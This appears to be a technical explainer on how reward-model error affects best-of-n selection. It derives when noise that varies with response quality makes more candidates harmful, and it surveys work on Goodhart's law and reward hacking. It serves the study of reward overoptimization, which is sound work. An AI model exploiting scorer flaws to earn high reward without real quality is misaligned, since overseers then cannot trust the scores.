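# Reward-model error that grows with extreme scores and distribution shift

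## Reward models, best-of-n selection and error whose size varies

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that estimates how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In best-of-n selection, they leave the language model unchanged, draw n responses to one prompt and return the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is simple and often works well, but choosing the highest score favours responses whose scores are too high. The harm depends on how large the scoring errors are and which responses have the large ones. The simplest mathematical analyses assume that errors have the same typical size for all prompts and responses.

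### How developers train a reward model and select with it

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade one on a scale, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces back to the matching of players in games, links those comparisons to scores:

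P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how developers usually train the model that assigns these scores. They take a language model, add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human choice.

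The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Sun goes further and argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. This is true for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores within one prompt.

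When answers can be checked, developers can instead train a verifier on responses labelled correct or incorrect. Its score estimates the probability that a response is correct. ("Scorer" here means either a reward model or a verifier.) Checkable answers also make best-of-n easy to evaluate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses to each prompt, checked each response, for example by running unit tests on code, and plotted the average correctness of the selected response for every n from 1 to 32. They point out that a larger n raises both the chance that a correct answer is among the candidates and the chance that one of the candidates exploits a flaw in the reward model.

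### Error, bias and variance

Let S be a response's score and R its true reward, the quality the score is supposed to measure, such as correctness or human preference. The error is e = S − R. Bias is the average error over some group of responses, and variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. Both depend on the group, and most confusion about "larger error" comes from not saying which group is meant.

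The definition needs S and R on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide. The choice of zero point matters little, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change which response is selected. Nonlinear rescaling matters more, because it can change how error variance depends on quality without changing the selection. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, note that taking logarithms can turn an error that grows with the true value into one with constant variance, and best-of-n selects the same response whether it ranks by S or log S. A claim that error variance rises with quality may therefore reflect the units as much as the reward model, and it is informative only if the scale is fixed or the claim is about ranks.

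Keogh and White also give the standard terms for measurements of this kind. In the classical model, the measured value equals the true value plus an error that has mean zero and constant variance and is independent of the true value. This error is homoscedastic because its variance is constant. Heteroscedastic error has a variance that depends on what is being measured. In their field, where people report their own diets, that variance typically rises with true intake. They treat systematic error separately. A constant shift, or a stretching that overstates large values and understates small ones, can occur even when the variance around it is constant.

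Overestimating every response by two points doesn't affect which one is selected, but overestimating only some of them can. Suppose a reward model adds a point to long responses and subtracts one from short ones. Among equally good responses, half of them long, the average error is zero and the variance is one. An analyst would call this error bias if they knew it depended on length, and noise if they didn't. Much of the variance in theoretical models probably comes from systematic errors like this.

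A reward model with a large error can still choose well. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model can order every pair correctly while its squared error is arbitrarily large, and that a small squared error does not guarantee a small ordering error. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a practical example with a language model as the judge. The judge's scores can correlate well with quality across a dataset, because they separate easy prompts from hard ones, even when the judge gives all four candidates for a particular prompt the same score. Selection on that prompt is then random, with an expected quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best candidate.

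### What the variance can depend on

There are at least four candidates, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The variance of the error may depend on true reward, written Var(e | R), which measures how widely scores scatter among responses of the same quality. It may depend on the score, written Var(e | S), which measures how widely true quality scatters among responses with the same score. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* describes a similar distinction in epidemiology between classical error, in which the measured value varies around the true one, and Berkson error, in which the true value varies around the measured one. Error may also grow with a response's distance from the training data, whatever its quality or score, and some prompts may be harder to score than others.

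Six invented responses to one prompt show how these come apart.

| Response | True reward R | Score S | Error e | Resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 | no |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| C | 3 | 5 | +2 | no |
| D | 7 | 5 | −2 | no |
| E | 7 | 7 | 0 | yes |
| F | 7 | 9 | +2 | no |

At both levels of true reward the errors are −2, 0 and +2, so the variance does not depend on R. It depends heavily on familiarity, since B and E have no error while the other four responses are off by two points. When the responses are sorted by score, the errors vary most in the middle of the range. C and D, which tie at 5, have errors four points apart, while the errors of the two lowest-scoring responses differ by only two points, as do those of the two highest.

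The *average* error rises from −1 in the lowest pair to 0 in the middle and +1 in the highest. This happens without any heteroscedasticity. If R and e are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, responses that score 4 have an average error of 2 and those that score 6 have an average error of 3, yet the variance of the error is one half at every score. High scores are overestimates on average under any ordinary noise, so observing that overestimation does not establish that the error variance is larger at high scores.

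Best-of-6 on the table returns F. Its score is two points too high, but no available response is better. If the errors for A and C are instead −7 and +7, C wins with a score of 10, though its true reward is 3. Making the error larger for poor responses in particular is enough to spoil the selection.

Differences between prompts matter mainly because they can create misleading patterns in pooled data. Suppose scores are noisy on hard prompts, where most responses are poor, and accurate on easy ones. Pooled data will then show larger errors at low true reward, even if the error variance is constant within each prompt. Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled pattern would be a poor guide to how error affects its selections.

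In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a reward model on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that its accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They offered three reasons. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, which would be a dependence on true reward. The training data contained few very good responses, which is closer to a dependence on distance. And two responses that both score highly will have similar scores, so even noise of constant size would reverse more of the pairs. The last reason requires no heteroscedasticity, and it cannot be distinguished from the other two using the accuracy curve alone.

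An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Error can be heavy-tailed without its typical size varying between responses, because every response can have the same error distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses heavy-tailed error and Gaussian error of varying size as separate cases. The two are easy to confuse in data. Suppose nine responses in ten have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1 and the tenth has Gaussian errors with standard deviation 5. Across all responses, about one error in 220 exceeds 10 in size, compared with about one in 17 million for a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. A histogram of these errors looks heavy-tailed although every component is Gaussian. The remedy differs, because here it would help to know which responses belong to the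 noisy tenth.

### Repeatable error and noise that averages away

An ordinary reward model is deterministic. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports its accuracy figures without error bars for this reason: a second pass over the same inputs would return the same scores. The error on a given response is then a fixed number, and "variance" describes how that number differs from response to response. (Training several reward models separately yields yet another spread, the disagreement of an ensemble, which serves as an estimate of uncertainty.)

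Language models prompted to act as judges are less stable because they usually sample their output at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score responses to 29 questions 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to rescoring alone. The standard deviation on one question was about 0.6 points, larger than the average gaps of 0.19 to 0.36 points between competitive responses.

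Averaging reduces noise of this kind. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the variance of an average of K independent scores falls in proportion to 1/K, while the bias stays the same. In its experiment, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one score to 77.5% with sixteen, and the gains tapered off because the remaining errors on hard examples were correlated. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise reports that a verifier that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to accept it too. In a study of essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges scored consistently but were each biased in their own direction, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

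Best-of-n selects for both kinds of error. With a noisy judge, the winner tends to be a response whose score was too high by chance. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the highest observed score can rise with n even when every candidate has the same average score. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) bound this effect in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. If the n scores are unbiased and their noise is independent, the best one overstates the winner's value by at most √((n−1)/(2n)) times the square root of the summed noise variances, even if the noise differs in size between candidates. A fresh score for the winner removes this overstatement.

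The response chosen by best-of-n selection tends to be one that the reward model scored too high. If the model is deterministic, rescoring the response doesn't help, because it gets the same score again. Only outside information can expose the error, such as a human judgement, a correctness check or a score from a differently trained model.

### Why the top of the score range matters

A score's quantile u is the share of the language model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no scores tie, the quantile of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner of best-of-n falls below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n u^(n−1), as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows step by step. The mean quantile is n/(n+1), and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares its measurements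 with this theoretical curve.

The density piles up near 1 quickly. The chance that the winner comes from above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^n:

| n | Winner above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

At n = 64, then, about half of all selections come from the top hundredth of the scores. Gui and colleagues combine the density with a calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward of responses at quantile u, to get the expected true reward of best-of-n:

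V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The curve uses only ranks, so stretching the score scale does not change it. It also shows that an average over all responses can reveal little about error at the highest scores. Suppose the average true reward Q is 0.8 throughout the top percentile, and a flaw in the reward model lowers it there to zero. The score on a benchmark that weights all quantiles equally falls by only 0.008, while the expected true reward from best-of-64 falls by 0.38.

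If a reward model's error is Gaussian, has constant variance and is independent of true reward, drawing more candidates does not lower the expected true reward. It is an open question whether real reward models make larger errors on the highest-scoring responses. They might do so because of those responses' quality, their scores or their distance from the training data. If they do, the other open question is at what n further candidates stop helping or begin to do harm.

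## Theory when the error variance is constant

The simplest model of best-of-n treats both true reward and error as normally distributed. For one prompt, the true reward R of a random response has mean 0 and standard deviation t, and the reward model adds an independent error e with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The score S = R + e then has variance t² + s². Real reward models are more complicated, but this model gives exact predictions to compare with the data before concluding that errors grow at the top of the score range.

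### What a score implies about true reward

Because the error is independent of R, the covariance of R and S is t². Now subtract the fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the score from the true reward. The remainder is uncorrelated with S, and for jointly normal variables this makes it independent of S. It follows that

E[R | S] = S × t² / (t² + s²)

Var(R | S) = t²s² / (t² + s²)

The best guess at the true reward is the score shrunk towards the mean, and its uncertainty is the same at every score. If t = s = 1, the expected true reward is half the score, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

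In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the shrinkage formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error isn't normal, provided the error stays within a narrow enough range. They interpret the formula as dividing the selection pressure between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

### How good the winner is

Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). The winner's expected score is m(n) × √(t² + s²), and shrinking it gives the winner's expected true reward:

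V(n) = m(n) × t² / √(t² + s²)

The rest of the score, m(n) × s² / √(t² + s²), is overestimate.

There is no exact general formula for m(n), but good approximations exist. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a polynomial in log n that is accurate from n = 2 to 300, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million. Both put m(64) at 2.34. With t = s = 1:

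| n | Best true reward among the candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

At every n the winner achieves 71% of the best available true reward. That percentage is the correlation between score and true reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes it as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the error variance divided by the variance of true reward. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

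A developer can estimate this correlation from ordinary pairwise accuracy. If score and true reward are normal with correlation ρ, they rank two random responses in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 75% for t = s = 1. By this formula, an accuracy of 70% implies that the winner achieves 59% of the best available true reward, 80% implies 81%, and 90% implies 95%. The measured accuracy therefore determines the whole predicted curve, apart from the units of true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same model of normal noise to relate a reward model's accuracy to the true reward lost by optimizing its score.

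With more noise, it takes more candidates to get the same result. If s doubles from 1 to 2, matching best-of-4 at s = 1 takes 12 candidates, and matching best-of-16 at s = 1 takes about 230.

### What the model predicts about drawing more candidates

True reward never falls as n grows, because m(n) always rises, though more and more slowly. In the example above, going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.52 to the winner's true reward, going from 16 to 64 adds 0.41, and going from 64 to 256 adds 0.34. Only the compute needed to generate and score candidates limits n. Gao and colleagues used this prediction to test whether independent normal noise was the only problem. If it were, true reward would have to rise whenever the score did, but in their experiments it eventually fell. They concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise contributed.

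The overestimate also grows with n, in proportion to m(n). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimates that contain errors. Suppose three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent standard normal error. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, which is entirely error. But the chosen response can still be better when the overestimate is larger. With t = s = 1, a response with the typical winning score for n = 4 has about a 15% chance of being worse than the average response. At the typical winning score for n = 64, the chance is about 1%, even though the overestimate is more than twice as large.

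In this model, penalizing uncertainty also doesn't help in choosing among the candidates. Var(R | S) is the same for all of them, so any penalty based on it lowers every score equally and leaves the winner unchanged. Shrinking the scores doesn't change the winner either, since it preserves their order. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that Bayesian correction accounts for the noise in a measurement but gives the chooser no information beyond that measurement. Correction does help when the alternative is outside the candidate pool. Suppose a developer can return the winner of best-of-64, which scored 3.31, or pay for a human answer known to be worth 2. The winner looks better on its raw score, but its shrunken estimate of 1.66 is below the value of the human answer.

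If the error is correlated with true reward but the two remain jointly normal, the shrinkage factor becomes (t² + c)/(t² + s² + 2c), where c is their covariance. Since c cannot be lower than −ts, the factor is always positive when t is larger than s. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves the corresponding result, that optimizing the score also optimizes the goal if the goal has a larger variance than the error. If the error has the larger variance and a strong enough negative correlation with true reward, the factor is negative and selection does harm from n = 2 onwards. In both cases V(n) is still a constant times m(n), so it can rise throughout or fall throughout but cannot rise and then fall.

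### When best-of-n can turn down

The calibration curve Q(u), the average true reward at score quantile u, determines the expected true reward of best-of-n even when R and e are not normally distributed:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

In the normal model, Q(u) is t²/√(t² + s²) times the standard normal quantile at u, and the integral reproduces the earlier formula.

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate:

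V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra candidate changes the selection only if it outscores the current best. The expected true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below u and the extra candidate above it. This weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the value of a 65th candidate (n = 64) depends mostly on how Q changes around the 98th and 99th percentiles.

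If Q never falls, adding candidates cannot lower the expected true reward. Gui and colleagues prove the stronger result that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q, because averaging over quantiles can remove turning points but cannot add them. If V(n) declines, Q must therefore decline somewhere, but a dip in Q may not make V(n) decline.

The same holds exactly for a candidate pool (a fixed set of responses to one prompt), with ranks in place of quantiles. Every turn in a plotted best-of-n curve has a matching turn in the average true reward by rank, although sampling noise may have produced both. The average V(n) over prompts depends on the average Q. If each prompt's curve has one peak, but the peaks are at different quantiles, the average curve can have several peaks.

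### Which errors keep the calibration curve rising

Suppose the error is still independent of true reward but need not be normal. Gui and colleagues prove that Q never falls, for any distribution of true reward on a bounded interval, exactly when the error's density is log-concave. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upwards. The logarithm of a normal density is a downward parabola, so it qualifies. (Normally distributed true reward is unbounded, but the shrinkage formula already covers that case.)

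An example in which answers are either wrong (R = 0) or right (R = 1) shows why the shape of the error distribution matters. A score of S can come from a wrong answer with an error of S or from a right answer with an error of S − 1. If p is the error density, seeing the score multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p(S − 1)/p(S). For normal error with standard deviation 1, this factor is 1.6 at a score of 1, 12 at a score of 3 and 90 at a score of 5. It grows because a wrong answer needs the larger error, which becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises. Log-concavity means that this ratio never falls as the score rises, whatever the gap between the two true rewards.

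Laplace error, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, is a borderline case. If its scale parameter is 1, the factor is 2.7 at every score above 1. When half the answers in the pool are right, best-of-n slowly approaches 100% correct under normal error but levels off at 73% under Laplace error, after which more candidates neither help nor hurt. With heavy-tailed error, which is not log-concave, the factor eventually falls back towards 1 as scores rise.

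Gui and colleagues checked these cases by simulation, with uniformly distributed true reward, n up to 512 and six correlations between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95. With normal error, true reward rose over the whole range of n at all six correlations. With Laplace error, it mostly levelled off, and no curve had a statistically supported decline.

If the error distribution is not log-concave, constant variance does not guarantee that a higher score means a higher expected true reward. Suppose half the answers are right, and the reward model scores nine answers in ten exactly (0 if wrong, 1 if right). It adds three points to the remaining tenth, chosen at random regardless of correctness. The error is bounded and independent of correctness, so its variance is the same for right and wrong answers. Yet every answer that scores 3 is wrong, while every answer that scores 1 is right. Best-of-n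 is correct 50% of the time at n = 1 and 80% at n = 4. It drops to 74% at n = 13, because the top-scoring answer is now often a wrong one with the bonus, and recovers to 96% at n = 64, when the pool usually contains a right answer with the bonus. A temporary fall in true reward therefore does not prove that error variance differs between responses.

When the error is normal, the slope of expected true reward against score also has a formula, which Gui and colleagues give as Var(R | S)/s². If true reward is normal too, the slope is constant. When answers are either right or wrong, Var(R | S) is the share of right answers at that score times the share of wrong ones, so it is largest where the two are equally common and shrinks towards zero at the highest scores. The spread of true quality among responses with the same score can thus depend strongly on the score even when the error variance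 is constant. Observing this dependence does not by itself show whether scores are noisier for good responses than for bad ones.

### Overestimation that increases with the score

Under any ordinary noise, high scores are overestimates on average, a pattern known as regression to the mean. In the normal model, the average error at a score of S is S × s²/(t² + s²), where s² is the variance of the error and t² is the variance of the true reward. The average error therefore rises linearly with the score, even though it is zero at every level of true reward.

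Testing whether the error variance changes requires measuring how widely the errors spread around the average overestimate at each score. The average overestimate can grow at an increasing rate even when the variance is constant. This happens when true reward has a ceiling, as correctness does, because expected true reward flattens near the ceiling while scores keep rising.

### Lower accuracy among the top-scoring candidates

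The normal model also predicts that a reward model will do worse on pairs of high-scoring responses than on random pairs, as the one that Bai and colleagues tested did. Given the two scores, the difference in true reward is normal, with a mean proportional to the difference in scores and a variance that doesn't depend on them. With t = s = 1, the higher-scoring response is really better with probability Φ(gap/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the gap is the difference in scores. A one-point gap gives 69% and a two-point gap gives 84%, wherever the pair lies in the score range. But responses from the top of the range have similar scores and similar true rewards, so the gaps are small:

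| Both responses come from | Expected pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| All responses | 75% |
| The top half by score | 67% |
| The top tenth | 62% |
| The top hundredth | 59% |

Statisticians call this range restriction. Here it removes 13 points of accuracy in the top tenth without any change in the noise.

The model is symmetric, so the bottom tenth also gives 62%. The middle tenth gives only 52%, because the scores there are packed even more closely. Comparing the top with the middle would make the reward model look *better* at the top. These results depend heavily on how the researcher forms the groups, so an accuracy for "high-scoring pairs" means little without the width of the score range.

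This problem has already arisen in research on automatic metrics for text summaries. Peyrard had found that the metrics disagreed more about high-scoring summaries, which suggested that they were less trustworthy there. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) attributed this pattern to differences in the width of the score ranges Peyrard compared. After controlling for width, disagreement was also high among low-scoring summaries.

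*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) directly measured how the gap in scores between summarization systems affects the metrics' correlation with human judgements. The correlation was low or even negative for pairs of systems with similar scores, and nearly perfect for pairs separated by large margins. Neither paper studied reward models, but the same arithmetic applies to any noisy score.

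How often selection finds the single best candidate is another misleading statistic. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates by simulation how strongly two normal variables must be correlated for the same item to rank first on both at least half the time. The required correlation is about 0.70 with six candidates and about 0.90 with 64. A reward model with a correlation of 0.71 therefore usually misses the best candidate once n reaches seven, but the true reward of its choices keeps rising as n grows.

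### Testing for more than the baseline

A loss of accuracy at the top is evidence of larger error only to the extent that it exceeds the loss expected under constant variance. The simplest check is to estimate ρ from the accuracy on all pairs of responses to the same prompt, then compute the accuracy that the normal model predicts for the top group. For a reward model with 75% overall accuracy, the normal model predicts about 62% in the top tenth, so observing 62% there is no evidence of larger error. Observing 55% would be evidence, but detecting that seven-point difference at two standard errors takes about 200 independent pairs.

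Even then the excess might come from the shape of the distributions. If most responses are nearly perfect, true rewards bunch together at the top, and accuracy falls there even among pairs with the same score gap.

When true rewards are known on a fixed scale, a cleaner test is to compare pairs of good responses with pairs of poor responses that have the same difference in true reward, choosing the pairs by true reward without regard to their scores. If errors are independent and normal with constant standard deviation s, the reward model orders each pair correctly with probability Φ(difference/(s√2)). For s = 1 and a difference of one point, this is 76%, whatever the distribution of true reward. Lower accuracy on the good pairs would then be evidence that error variance rises with true reward. Selecting high-scoring pairs afterwards would bias the comparison, because high-scoring responses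 are more likely to have positive errors.

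## Theory when the error variance depends on true quality

Normal error of constant size makes best-of-n less effective, but it never makes extra candidates harmful. They can be harmful when the size of the error depends on the true reward R. Suppose the error is still normal with mean zero at every level of true reward, so the reward model has no bias towards good or bad responses, but its standard deviation is a function σ(r) of that level. If σ(r) is large for good responses, the noise helps selection at large n, but if it is large for bad responses, the selected response can have a lower true reward than one picked at random.

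### Three reward models with the same pairwise accuracy

Take a prompt to which half the responses are right (R = 1) and half are wrong (R = 0), and compare three reward models. The first has an error standard deviation of 1 on wrong answers and 0.5 on right ones. The second has 0.79 on both. The third has 0.5 on wrong answers and 1 on right ones. All three score a random right answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time, because that probability depends only on the sum of the two variances. They select very differently:

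| n | Winner right, noisier on wrong answers | Winner right, equal noise | Winner right, noisier on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 4 | 73% | 78% | 83% |
| 16 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 64 | 50% | 96% | over 99% |
| 256 | 27% | 98% | over 99% |

Best-of-2 makes a single comparison, so it depends only on pairwise accuracy and the three models tie. At larger n their results differ, and the model with noisier scores for wrong answers does best at n = 5 but is no better than chance at n = 64 and much worse than chance at n = 256.

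Large errors produce both very high and very low scores, but only the very high ones affect best-of-n, because it picks the response with the top score. The noisier group therefore supplies more than its share of the top scores. In the first model, a score of 2 doubles the odds that an answer is right, but a score of 3 divides them by about 17, because scoring 3 takes an error of three standard deviations for a wrong answer and four for a right one.

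Extra noise on right answers lowers accuracy when n is small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both right and wrong answers, best-of-4 picks a right answer 87% of the time and best-of-16 does so 98.4% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation for right answers lowers best-of-4 accuracy to 83% but raises best-of-16 accuracy to 99.2%.

### Why the noisiest level wins in the limit

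Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they call "scale beats shift". They assume that true reward is bounded, that σ(r) is continuous, and that σ(r) is largest at a single level r*, which the language model's responses can reach. Under these assumptions, the winner's expected true reward V(n) converges to r* as n grows.

The log-likelihood shows why. A response with true reward r scores s only if its error is s − r. Apart from a constant, the log of the probability density of that score is

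−(s − r)² / (2σ²(r)) − log σ(r)

= −s² / (2σ²(r)) + s r / σ²(r) − r² / (2σ²(r)) − log σ(r)

The first term on the second line grows with the square of the score s and depends on the true reward r only through σ. The next term depends on r directly but grows only in proportion to s. If σ is constant, the s² term is the same for every response and cancels out of any comparison. The comparison then depends on the term in s, which favours the highest true reward. If σ varies, the s² term eventually outweighs all the others and favours the level of r with the largest σ.

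To prove this, Gui and colleagues compare responses whose σ is at least some amount η below its maximum with responses whose σ is within η/2 of the maximum. Far above every possible true reward, a wider normal curve has the higher density. This gives an upper bound on the density of the quieter group and a lower bound on that of the noisier group. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound shrinks like exp(−cs²) for some positive c as the score s grows, so almost every response with an extreme score has a σ close to the maximum. Because σ is continuous and reaches its maximum only at r*, the true reward of those responses must be close to r*. Normal errors have no upper limit, so the winner's score rises indefinitely with n and V(n) approaches r*.

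As long as the noisiest responses occur at all, the limit does not depend on how common they are or on how accurate the reward model is overall. If r* is below the average true reward, best-of-n with enough candidates does worse than random selection.

The failure can occur with non-normal errors and doesn't depend on the score's units. Gui and colleagues show that, when answers are either right or wrong, the ratio of the two groups' score densities at the top of the range determines the limit. If the upper tails differ in shape, the group with the heavier tail supplies the extreme scores. If the shapes match, the group with the larger scale does. Average score matters only when both shape and scale are equal.

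### Errors proportional to true reward

Multiplicative error is a simple case. Let S = R(1 + e), where e is now a relative error, normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀. The error in the score is then Re, with standard deviation σ₀|R|. If true rewards run from 0 to 1, the best responses have the noisiest scores, and the true reward of the selected response converges to the highest level as selection strengthens.

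Suppose true rewards range from −2 to 1. The noisiest level is −2, so best-of-n converges to the worst responses available. To score 4, a response with R = 1 needs a relative error of +3, and a response with R = −2 needs one of −3, since −2 × (1 − 3) = 4. These two errors are equally likely. To score 6, the good response needs an error of +5, while the bad one needs only −4. With σ₀ = 1, the score density at 6 is about 45 times as high for the bad response as for the good one.

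Under multiplicative error, the zero point of the quality scale matters, although it usually doesn't for best-of-n. Zero is the quality at which the reward model makes no mistakes, so moving it changes which responses have the noisiest scores. "The error grows in proportion to quality" is therefore an incomplete description unless the zero point is also given.

If true rewards run from −1 to 1, σ is equally large at both ends and smaller in between. The s² terms at the two ends are then equal, so the term in s decides between them and favours the high-reward end. Gui and colleagues simulated a symmetric case with uniformly distributed true reward, and the winner's true reward kept rising up to n = 512. Noise that grows towards both extremes is therefore not enough to cause a failure.

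### Simulations with graded quality

Gui and colleagues tested the theorem in twelve simulated settings. True reward R was uniform between −√3 and √3, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error was normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to exp(R/√3) in six settings and to exp(−R/√3) in the other six. The standard deviation was therefore about 7.4 times as large at one end of the range as at the other. Within each group of six, the overall correlation between score and true reward ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

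When the noise grew with quality, all six curves were highest at n = 512, the largest n tested. When the noise shrank with quality, four of the six had a statistically supported decline. These four peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The largest fall from the peak to n = 512 was 1.939. No average can exceed √3, about 1.73, so that curve must have ended below zero, the value of random selection.

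One of the failing reward models ranked pairs correctly 82.8% of the time. Under the constant-variance normal model, that accuracy would mean the winner gets about 86% of the best available true reward at every n. Accuracy on random pairs doesn't show which responses have the large errors, so it can't rule out this failure.

The results do not support a decline by n = 512 in the curves with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, although the theorem implies that both must eventually fall to the worst level.

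### Four patterns for correct and incorrect answers

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse the case where every answer is either correct or incorrect. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Correct answers all have the same true reward, as do incorrect answers, so the variance of the scores within each group is the variance of the reward model's errors. Each group's average score can take any value, so the reward model may be biased as well as noisy.

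For normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). An advantage in the mean is worth the same at every n, while an advantage in the standard deviation keeps growing. The means decide whether best-of-2 improves on a single response, and the standard deviations decide the limit:

| | Correct answers have the larger variance | Incorrect answers have the larger variance |
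|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises throughout | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls throughout |

When two normal groups differ in both mean and variance, these are the only possible shapes. The log of the density ratio is quadratic in the score, so the calibration curve changes direction at most once, and V(n) cannot change direction more often than the curve does. If the variances are equal, the share of responses from the group with the higher mean approaches 1 as the score increases.

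Yano and colleagues simulated all four cases, with between 5% and 50% of answers correct, and found the predicted shapes. The share of correct answers doesn't affect the limit, provided it is neither zero nor one, because its effect on √(2 ln m) shrinks toward zero as n grows.

The bottom-left cell is the most surprising. A reward model that prefers the incorrect answer in most pairs can still select correct answers almost every time at large n, if its scores vary more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The top-right cell is more worrying in practice, because the reward model does well in pairwise tests and helps at small n. Yano and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking. In the real scores they examined, incorrect answers often had the larger variance.

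### A noisy middle

The responses with the noisiest scores need not be the worst ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true reward R is standard normal and therefore unbounded. Responses with R between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and the reward model scores all other responses exactly. The errors average zero at every level of true reward and have light tails. If the variance were 4 everywhere, the expected true reward would be a fifth of the score, so it would grow without limit as the score increased.

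In the example, a response scored without error gets a score of s only if its true reward is s, and the density of such responses falls as exp(−s²/2). The density of responses from the noisy band falls more slowly, at about the rate exp(−s²/8). Nearly all the extreme scores therefore come from the band, where no response has a true reward above 1.

The expected true reward tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. The variance is constant inside the band, so the term in s determines the limit. The weight of level r grows as exp(rs/4), which gives the most weight to the band's upper edge. The approach to the limit is slow and uneven. The average true reward is about 0.87 for responses that score 2, 0.29 for a score of 4, and 0.56 for a score of 10. Only about one response in two million scores above 10.

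The correction doesn't undermine their argument that unbiased, light-tailed error can stop true reward from growing. About 16% of responses have a true reward above 1. The reward model scores all of them without error, but at large n the highest-scoring response is almost always a mediocre one whose error happens to be large and positive. Making a reward model accurate on excellent responses is therefore not enough if its errors on ordinary ones remain large.

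*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also finds that light tails offer no protection when the error depends on the goal. In one of its constructions, a lighter error tail makes the expected value of the goal fall to zero sooner.

### Noise that varies for reasons unrelated to quality

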